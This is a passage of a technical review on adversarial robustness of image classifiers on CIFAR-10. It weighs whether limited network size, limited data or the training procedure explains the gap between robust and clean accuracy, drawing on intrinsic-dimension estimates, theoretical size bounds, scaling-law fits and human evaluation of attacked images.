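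Pope and colleagues tested their method of estimating intrinsic dimension on images from a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Fixing all but ten of the numbers limits the intrinsic dimension to at most ten, and the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs were near ten. With 64 or 128 free numbers, however, the estimates levelled off at about 32. When they added 2,560-dimensional noise to CIFAR-10, the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. The method can therefore return values far below the true dimension, so its estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 is not a reliable upper limit.

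Other methods give widely different estimates of intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues list three alternatives that give 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, obtain between 16 and 34 for CIFAR-10's pictures of birds and cats. They also find that differences in contrast between images can distort the result. One of their estimates for ImageNet's koalas rose from 25 to 72 after they gave all images the same contrast. For the handwritten digit 1, estimates from the eight methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) range from 8 to 85.

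The highest dimension estimates come from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. If data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface in $d$ dimensions, adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ spreads them in the $d-k$ directions that lead off the surface, so the probability density at a data point falls like $\sigma^{-(d-k)}$. A diffusion model provides the rate of this fall, which gives $k$. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) uses this approach to estimate a dimension of about 130 for MNIST and argues that methods based on neighbours underestimate the dimension of images. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) agrees, and cites diffusion-based values of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

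Estimates of dimension may disagree partly because they use different scales. A method that adds noise does not count directions in which the images vary by less than the noise, so adding more noise lowers the estimate. For robustness, the relevant scale is roughly that of the perturbation and the separation. Neighbouring images in CIFAR-10 are much farther apart than the perturbation radius, so estimates based on distances between neighbours may miss variation that matters for robustness.

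### The size bounds for CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues state their bounds up to unknown constants. Setting these constants to 1 and inserting the measured values gives rough figures for CIFAR-10, which are illustrative and not published results.

With $d=3{,}072$ and $2\varepsilon=0.2$, the general lower bound $(2\varepsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$ is about $10^{358}$ parameters. This is the requirement for the hardest labellings of a grid that fills the whole pixel space. Each point of that grid is an image in which every pixel value independently takes one of five levels, and almost all of these images look like static. The bound is therefore not an estimate of how many parameters a network needs for photographs.

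For data on a manifold, the lower bound on the number of parameters is $(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/k})^{-k/2}$. At the measured separation of $2\varepsilon=0.2$ and $k=26$, the bound is about 0.00004, so it rules out no network. It exceeds 1 only if $k$ is above $(2\varepsilon)^2d$, or about 123. If $\varepsilon$ were 8/255, the smallest value that still allows robustness at the usual radius, the bound at $k=26$ would still be only 145.

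| Intrinsic dimension | Lower bound at $2\varepsilon=0.2$ | Lower bound at $2\varepsilon=16/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.00004 | 145 |
| 100 | 0.006 | $9\times10^{22}$ |
| 200 | $4\times10^{10}$ | $8\times10^{60}$ |
| 500 | $10^{76}$ | $10^{202}$ |

If the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 were in the hundreds, the bound would require a network far larger than any used in practice. The bound also applies to clean classification, and practical networks classify about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The labels of CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be among the hard labellings in that proof, whatever the value of $k$.

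A low intrinsic dimension does not rule out a size gap either. Suppose an image consists of 26 blocks of about 118 equal pixel values each. The ℓ∞ distance between two such images is the largest difference between corresponding blocks, so the grid distribution can be embedded in these images as if they had only 26 dimensions. With five levels per block, there are $5^{25}$, or about $3\times10^{17}$, positions. The published exponent of $(k-1)/6$ gives a lower bound of only about 800 parameters, but the improved exponent of $(k-1)/2$ gives about $5\times10^8$, roughly twelve times the size of the 34-layer Wide ResNet. A threshold on one block would still be enough to classify the clean images. The size gap thus depends on the labels, which can be too irregular for current networks even in 26 dimensions.

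The upper bounds are too large to settle the matter. At a radius of 8/255 and $2\varepsilon=0.2$, the robustness ratio is 0.31. The construction for arbitrary separated data then has about $10^{3574}$ parameters, and the construction for a 26-dimensional manifold has about $10^{607}$ if its exponent is $k\ln d$. A simpler network that stores images and copies the label of the nearest one needs far fewer parameters. It must have a stored image of the correct class within 0.137 of every possible image, which on a manifold of moderate size takes about $3\times10^{22}$ stored images and $10^{26}$ parameters. The theorems therefore leave open whether a robust network for 26-dimensional data could be much smaller than those in use or would have to be too large for any computer.

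### Settings in which moderate networks generalize robustly

Two positive results show that a network can fit its training set robustly and still be robust on new data. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* concerns what networks can represent. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has the label $+1$. The theorem assumes that $p$ has $s$ bounded derivatives and always differs from 1/2 by more than some $\zeta$. There are then networks that minimize the adversarial training loss and have nearly optimal robust test error, with a number of parameters of order

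$$\zeta^{-d/s}\log(1/\zeta)+N.$$

Such a network follows a smooth classifier except near training points, where it also fits any incorrect labels. This adds errors only in small cubes around those points. The additional robust test error is bounded by a term of order $N(4\delta)^d$, times a factor that depends on how unevenly the data are distributed. For CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, $N(4\delta)^d$ is about $10^{-2764}$.

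The smoothness requirement is severe, because a moderately sized network is enough only if about 200 derivatives are bounded. If every label is at least 90% certain, $\zeta$ can be 0.4. With $d=3{,}072$, the term $\zeta^{-d/s}$ is about $10^{122}$ for 10 derivatives, $10^{12}$ for 100 and $10^6$ for 200.

The bound on those derivatives must also be small enough, because the hidden constants depend on it. For example, $\sin(5\pi x)$ changes sign every 0.2, and all its derivatives are bounded, but the 200th reaches about $10^{239}$. Assuming smoothness with moderate constants therefore assumes the disputed point, that the labels do not change irregularly over short distances.

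The theorem also requires the perturbation radius to be less than one-sixth of the smallest distance between any two training images. The paper suggests that CIFAR-10 can satisfy this because half that distance is at most $N^{-1/d}$, which is close to 1, but an upper limit doesn't show that the distance is large enough. In the random-label measurement of Yang and colleagues, two training images were 0.125 apart, so the radius would have to be below 0.021, or about 5/255, which is smaller than the usual 8/255.

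Another assumption is that the data have a density within fixed factors of a uniform one. Data confined to a low-dimensional surface violate this, because the surface has no volume.

The second result covers training as well. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, consider two clusters of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a share of up to $\beta$ of the labels flipped. They train a two-layer network by gradient descent against ℓ2 perturbations of length up to $\delta$. The network eventually fits every training point robustly, including those with flipped labels. If $\delta$ is small enough relative to $\|\mu\|$, its robust test error is with high probability at most

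$$\beta+2\exp\left(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|}{C}\sqrt{\frac Nd}-\frac{\delta}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right),$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. When the exponential term is small, the error is close to $\beta$, the unavoidable error from random label flips. The width of the network need only grow with the logarithm of $N$.

These data are far simpler than photographs. A linear classifier that computes the sign of $\mu\cdot x$ is already robust, so robustness does not require a larger network. The theorem also requires $d$ to be at least of order $N^2$. CIFAR-10 has $d=3{,}072$ and $N^2=2.5\times10^9$. Ignoring constants, the theorem would allow only about 55 training images at that dimension.

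This condition may be stronger than necessary. Wang and colleagues simulated training with 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, which violates it, and the robust test error still approached 10%, the proportion of labels that were flipped. Their perturbations were 5% to 15% of $\|\mu\|$, which is half the distance between the cluster centres. The comparable ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 30%, although the norms differ. Wang and colleagues see no conflict between their result and the robust overfitting observed in practice, because their theorem assumes a specific kind of data and limits the perturbation.

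### Why real boundaries could still be complex

Real images have several features that these simple models lack and that could support the size account. One is that real attacks can leave the manifold, which the upper bound of Li and colleagues does not allow for. A robust classifier has to be correct throughout a 3,072-dimensional region around the manifold, which could make the boundary more complicated. This alone does not make the required size exponential in 3,072, because the network that stores images handles attacks in every direction, and the number of images it stores depends mainly on the manifold.

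Classes can also differ in fine details. A cat and a dog may have the same colour, pose and background, and a perturbation may hide the clearest remaining difference. The classifier must then rely on weaker cues, and the right way to combine them might vary between kinds of image. This would resemble the grid, where hiding one coordinate leaves a classifier with only a long list of cases. The measured separation does not exclude this, because it holds for random labels too.

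If the diffusion-based estimates are right, even handwritten digits vary in more than 100 ways. Such high-dimensional variation could also make the boundary complex, but only if the label depends on it in an irregular way. When Pope and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10, the dimension of the data rose by hundreds or thousands while the labels stayed the same. The networks then needed more examples, but a classifier that could filter out the noise would not have to be much larger.

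Human vision provides some evidence that the labels are regular. People still recognise photographs after perturbations of the usual size, which are hard to see. The human brain has far fewer than $10^{358}$ connections, so if people are robust to all such perturbations, the general lower bound cannot hold for photographs. But attackers design their perturbations to fool a particular network, and people might do worse against perturbations designed to fool them. Even if people are fully robust, the smallest robust network could be much larger than current ones.

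### What measurement would decide the matter

Whether natural images resemble the distributions used in the proofs depends mainly on how well the labels of some images predict the labels of others after an attack has removed the easy cues. On a randomly labelled grid, the labels of some points do not predict the labels of others at all. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks do far better than guessing under attack, so a large part of the labelling must be regular. The labels of the images these networks get wrong may be irregular, or they may follow patterns that the networks have not learned.

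Intrinsic dimension cannot distinguish these possibilities. Pope and colleagues calculate it from the images alone, so shuffling the labels would not change their estimate for CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues' newer estimates use images of one class at a time, so they do not describe the boundary between classes either.

A more direct test could use the generative network of Pope and colleagues, which can produce any number of labelled images with a chosen upper limit on their dimension. They used ordinary training to teach a ResNet-18 to tell basenjis from beagles. It needed more training examples when the images had more free dimensions, but the number of pixels made little difference.

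In a reliable version of this experiment, the experimenter would train networks of many sizes on fresh images until more data no longer helped, then record the smallest network that reached, say, 90% robust accuracy at each dimension. If that size grew by a constant factor with every added dimension, the result would support the network size explanation. Slow growth would be evidence against it, at least for generated images. The experimenter would also have to check that the two classes remain separated, because otherwise a robust classifier might not exist.

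Training a network of moderate size to be robust would prove that such a network exists, but failing to do so would be less conclusive, because the training method might be the reason rather than the size. The same applies to photographs, where high robust accuracy on new images with a network of practical size would refute the size explanation for that dataset and perturbation radius.

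## What changes robust test accuracy in experiments

Experiments that change only the network size, only the training images or only the training procedure can help distinguish between the competing explanations, because the explanations predict different effects on robust test accuracy.

| Account | Only the network grows | Only the training set grows | Only the procedure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
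| Size | Slow rise at practical sizes | Levels off well below clean accuracy | Levels off well below clean accuracy |
| Data | Little or no rise | Rises toward clean accuracy | Little or no rise |
| Training | Rises if larger networks are easier to train well | Rises if new images steer training to a better network | Rises |

The size account's predictions follow from Li and Li's ordering, under which a network ten times as large as today's would still be far too small.

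If robust accuracy grows slowly with network size, that is consistent with both the size account and the data account, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A large gain at fixed size is more informative because it shows that the network had not yet reached the highest robust accuracy possible at its size. The training account is the hardest to refute because more parameters or more images could also help training find a better network.

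### Larger networks

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The network with ten times the basic width has about 36 million parameters, and its robust test accuracy fell from 56.8% at its best checkpoint to 48.6% at the end of training. The network with twenty times the basic width has about 146 million parameters. It was more accurate at both stages, but its robust test accuracy still fell late in training, from 58.2% to 51.2%.

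In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Wide ResNets that varied in both depth (28 to 46 layers) and width (ten to twenty times the basic width), once on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images alone and once with 500,000 additional photographs. They did not adjust the training settings for network size, and they chose checkpoints using held-out images. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% for the smallest network to 53.2% for the largest without the additional photographs, and from 58.4% to 61.1% with them.

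Robust accuracy also depends on how a network's parameters are divided between depth and width. A network with 46 layers and a width factor of 15 had about one point higher robust accuracy than one with 28 layers and a width factor of 20, though the two take about the same time to train.

Using the same training settings for every network size can distort the comparison. Wu, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) with TRADES, whose weight $\beta$ balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD.

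| Width | Parameters | Robust accuracy at $\beta=6$ | Best $\beta$ tried | Robust accuracy at best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 million | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 46 million | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

At the usual $\beta$ of 6, increasing the width from 5 to 10 does not seem to improve robust test accuracy, but with a suitable $\beta$ for each width, it adds 0.8 points. Tuning has a larger effect in standard adversarial training, where increasing the width from 1 to 10 adds 2.1 points with the usual objective and 6.5 points when Wu and colleagues adjust the weight of the attack term for each width.

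To explain this, Wu and colleagues split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and its prediction must stay the same under every allowed perturbation. At $\beta=6$, increasing the network's width factor from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered the share of images with stable predictions from 69.3% to 67.3%. Wider networks therefore need stronger regularization to keep their predictions stable.

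Wu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how steeply the loss changes with the input, for networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The bound grows with the square root of the width. An upper bound alone does not show that the loss is steeper in wider networks, but it generally was in their measurements during training. According to Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, more parameters make a smoother fit possible, but training evidently does not produce one by itself.

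The studies found fairly similar gains from larger networks, despite their different settings. The next table shows the average gain per doubling of the number of parameters for each comparison. All its networks have a width factor of at least 10. The row for Wu and colleagues comes from a separate experiment that used automatic tuning of $\beta$ and the same kind of additional photographs.

| Study | Training images | Parameters | Robust accuracy | Gain per doubling |
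|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 50,000 | 36 to 146 million | 56.8% to 58.2% | 0.7 points |
| Gowal and colleagues | 50,000 | 36 to 262 million | 50.8% to 53.2% | 0.9 points |
| Gowal and colleagues | 550,000 | 36 to 262 million | 58.4% to 61.1% | 1.0 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 550,000 | 36 to 146 million | 60.0% to 61.8% | 0.9 points |

If each doubling of the parameter count adds about one point of robust accuracy, a network with 60% robust accuracy and 90% clean accuracy would need around 30 doublings, or about a billion times as many parameters, to close the gap.

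### A scaling law for size and data

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues varied both network size and the amount of training data, training eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. Most images appeared only once in a training run, so the networks had little opportunity to memorize them.

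The images came from diffusion models of varying quality. Quality is measured here by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. For a network with $P$ parameters, $N$ training images and an FID of $F$, the fitted robust test loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{N^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

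The three terms stand for limited network size, limited data, and a remainder that neither a larger network nor more data can remove. Robust accuracy against 40 steps of PGD is close to $1.2575-0.7496\,L$.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the size term by $2^{-0.24}$, a reduction of about 15%. This corresponds to a gain in robust accuracy of 1.2 points for a network with 36 million parameters and 0.7 points for one with 366 million, similar to the gains in the earlier experiments. Halving the size term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 20 times as many images.

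Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network has 94 layers, sixteen times the basic width and 366 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, some of which were real. Its accuracy was 93.7% on clean test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, which was a record for CIFAR-10 at that radius in 2024. With this network's size, the 500 million images and an FID of 1.65 as inputs, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of 73.6%. Each prediction below was made by changing one of these inputs, and is an illustration rather than a published result.

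| Change | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Unlimited network size | 78.1% |
| Unlimited number of generated images | 79.3% |
| Perfect image quality | 78.0% |
| All three | 89.8% |

According to the formula, size accounts for about 4 of the 26 points that this network loses, and no single shortage explains its low robust accuracy.

The fit is limited evidence about the size gap because its formula adds the terms for size and data, so it cannot represent networks that are too small to benefit from more data, although such networks exist. Bartoldson and colleagues also excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters from the fit when the training set was large and of good quality, because the smallest ones did worse than the formula predicts. Adding them back hardly changed the exponents, but their poor results suggest that size becomes a constraint when data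 are plentiful.

The fit also covers a narrow range of sizes, with the largest network having about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. If some test images required exponentially many parameters, robust accuracy on them would look constant over this range, and the lost accuracy would be part of the remainder. The remainder of about 10 points could therefore include errors that a large enough network would avoid, though it may also have a different cause.

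Computing power limits robust accuracy in practice. An adversarial training step with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that additional computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on attacked images with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

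### More images for a network of fixed size

Adding images raises robust accuracy much more than adding parameters does. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 photographs that Yair Carmon and colleagues had selected in 2019 from a large collection of small web images and labelled with an ordinary classifier. For the same 36-million-parameter network with the same standard objective, the photographs raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%. At the estimated one point per doubling of parameters, the same gain would take nearly 200 times as many parameters.

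Extra training images have to resemble those of the original task to improve robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues selected new sets from the same collection, robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. The larger sets contain more images that fit none of the ten classes well.

Diffusion models removed this restriction because they can generate any number of images in the style of CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used up to 50 million generated images. The table compares two Wide ResNets and gives their robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack or a similarly strong combination of attacks. The results with the older diffusion model come from Rebuffi and colleagues (2021).

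| Additional images | 28 layers, 36 million parameters | 70 layers, 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| 500,000 photographs | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| 1 million from an older diffusion model | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 1 million from a newer diffusion model | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| 50 million from a newer diffusion model | 67.2% | 70.7% |

The left column overstates the effect of the generated images, because its first entry comes from standard adversarial training and the other entries also benefit from better training methods. The right column is a fairer comparison, because its first network already used TRADES, a smoother activation function than ReLU and an average of the parameters over time. A network of the same architecture trained with 50 million generated images had 13.5 points higher robust accuracy.

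It also trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 200, with 50,000 images still counted as one epoch. Longer training without new images is unlikely to explain the gain, because Gowal and colleagues found that the smaller network had slightly lower robust accuracy after 400 epochs than after 200, even though they chose the best checkpoint each time.

Robust accuracy depends on the quality of the generated images as well as their number. With a million images and the same batch size and number of epochs, replacing the older diffusion model with the newer one raised robust accuracy from 61.5% to 63.4% for the smaller network and from 63.7% to 65.5% for the larger one.

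More data also reduce the late decline in robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues report that their generated images eliminate it. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the 500,000 photographs and found no steady decline, but robust accuracy fluctuated by almost ten points from epoch to epoch. The best checkpoint had 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% without the photographs, but the last five epochs with the photographs averaged 52.9%.

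Robust accuracy also improved on other datasets. Using a million or more generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 42.7% on CIFAR-100 with the 70-layer network, compared with 30.0% for the same architecture without additional images. On SVHN, the 28-layer network improved from 56.8% to 64.0%.

In 2020, the best network with 267 million parameters had 65.9% robust accuracy, even when trained on additional photographs. By 2023, a network with 36 million parameters had 67.3%. These results contradict the prediction that practical networks have already reached the highest robust accuracy their size allows.

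### Whether generated images count as more data

For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model of Wang, Pang and colleagues was trained on the same 50,000 training images, so its output cannot contain information about photographs beyond what those images and the model's design provide. The gain from generated images is therefore weaker evidence for the data account than it seems. Training the diffusion model and then the classifier amounts to one procedure that turns 50,000 images into a classifier with 70.7% robust accuracy.

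This refutes the strongest version of the data account up to that level. The 50,000 images contained enough information to train a much more robust classifier than standard adversarial training had produced from them. In this sense, adding generated images is more like changing the training procedure than adding new data. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which no procedure can make up for missing examples, does not describe CIFAR-10 at these accuracies.

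The improvement may occur because the training set becomes too large for the network to memorize robustly. For 50 million images of CIFAR-10's size, the robust memorization construction needs $Nd \approx 1.5\times10^{11}$ parameters, nearly 600 times as many as the larger network has. The network therefore cannot use that construction to treat each image separately, and would have to rely more on regularities that many images share. This explanation is unproven, because other ways of memorizing may need fewer parameters.

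Results on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, support the data account better than those on CIFAR-10 do. At a radius of 8/255, the 28-layer network had 21.6% robust accuracy without generated images. Adding a million images from a diffusion model trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%. With a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.3%. The two runs with generated images also mixed them with original images in different proportions, but the gap in accuracy is large enough to suggest that new information matters here.

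### Changes to the training procedure alone

Some improvements need neither more parameters nor more images of any kind. One is weight averaging, which keeps a running average $\theta'$ of the parameters $\theta$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

With $\tau=0.995$, the average covers roughly the last 200 steps. The network classifies test images with $\theta'$, while training continues with $\theta$. For the 36-million-parameter network, Gowal and colleagues gained 1.4 points from averaging without additional photographs and 0.7 points with them. The averaged network also stayed near its highest robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less. Averaging therefore reduces the late decline but may not eliminate it.

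TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points over standard adversarial training on the same 50,000 images, and the smoother activation function raised it by 0.6. A 34-layer network with 186 million parameters had 52.9% robust accuracy after standard adversarial training and 56.8% after Gowal and colleagues combined all three improvements. This gain of almost four points, with the same images and layers, is about as large as the gain from four doublings of network size.

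Distillation would provide a similar test. It trains a small network to imitate the predictions of a more robust, usually larger one. If this makes the small network more robust than training on labels does, its size was not what limited its robustness before.

With the same amount of computation, a smaller network can reach higher robust accuracy than a larger one, because each training step takes less computation and the network can be trained on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using as much computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues had used for one with 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the larger one reached 70.7%. Both are Wide ResNets, but the smaller one is deeper and narrower.

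### What the gains imply about higher accuracies

A network with 79 million parameters reaches 71.6% robust accuracy, so this size is enough for that accuracy, provided AutoAttack misses few successful perturbations. The same network might be unable to reach 75%, whatever the data or training procedure. Each improvement at a fixed size rules out size as the obstacle up to the new accuracy, but size could still prevent higher accuracy.

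Some results suggest that network size matters more when there is more training data. With 50 million generated images, robust accuracy was 3.5 points higher for the network with 267 million parameters than for the one with 36 million, or about 1.2 points per doubling of network size. This is slightly more than in the experiments with fewer images. The larger network was also trained for longer, which may account for part of the difference.

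*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports a related pattern for guaranteed robustness. The gains from adding training data eventually diminish if the network stays the same size. Training for more epochs on a fixed training set also brings diminishing gains. Limited network size would produce the diminishing gains from data, but so would any power law in the number of images, including the one that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted. Under a power law like this, each doubling of the number of images helps less than the one before.

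If some CIFAR-10 images do require an enormous network, they must be among the 26.3% of test images on which the record network fails.

### Perturbations that also fool people

Some of these failures may not be due to the network, because attacks can also make images harder for people to recognize. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. On average, these three people correctly identified about 64% of the images, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions.

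Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants chose the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the perturbation had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people are right about every image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set is 90.5%, close to the 89.8% that the scaling law predicts for unlimited size and perfect, unlimited data. The invalid images could therefore explain the remainder in the formula without a size gap.

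The two figures could agree partly by coincidence. The first comes from three people who knew the dataset well, and the second comes from extrapolating far beyond the networks in the experiment. The attacks also targeted the network, not the people.

The invalid images also bear on the size theorems' assumption that the classes are more than twice the perturbation radius apart. Yang and colleagues found that this holds for the CIFAR-10 images themselves. But if a perturbation of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into one that could pass for an ordinary photograph of a dog, and such a photograph can occur in the data, then the two classes are too close together for a classifier of any size to be robust on both pictures.

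Training may have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image of a horse that, after an attack, people could take for either a dog or a horse, although its label is still "horse". Training on such examples teaches the network a label that no longer fits the image. The researchers suggest leaving invalid images out of training as well, which would change neither the network's size nor the amount of information in the original dataset.

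Nearly all of this evidence comes from Wide ResNets on small images. Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests with other architectures and with ImageNet, where both the gain from larger networks and the share of invalid images could differ.
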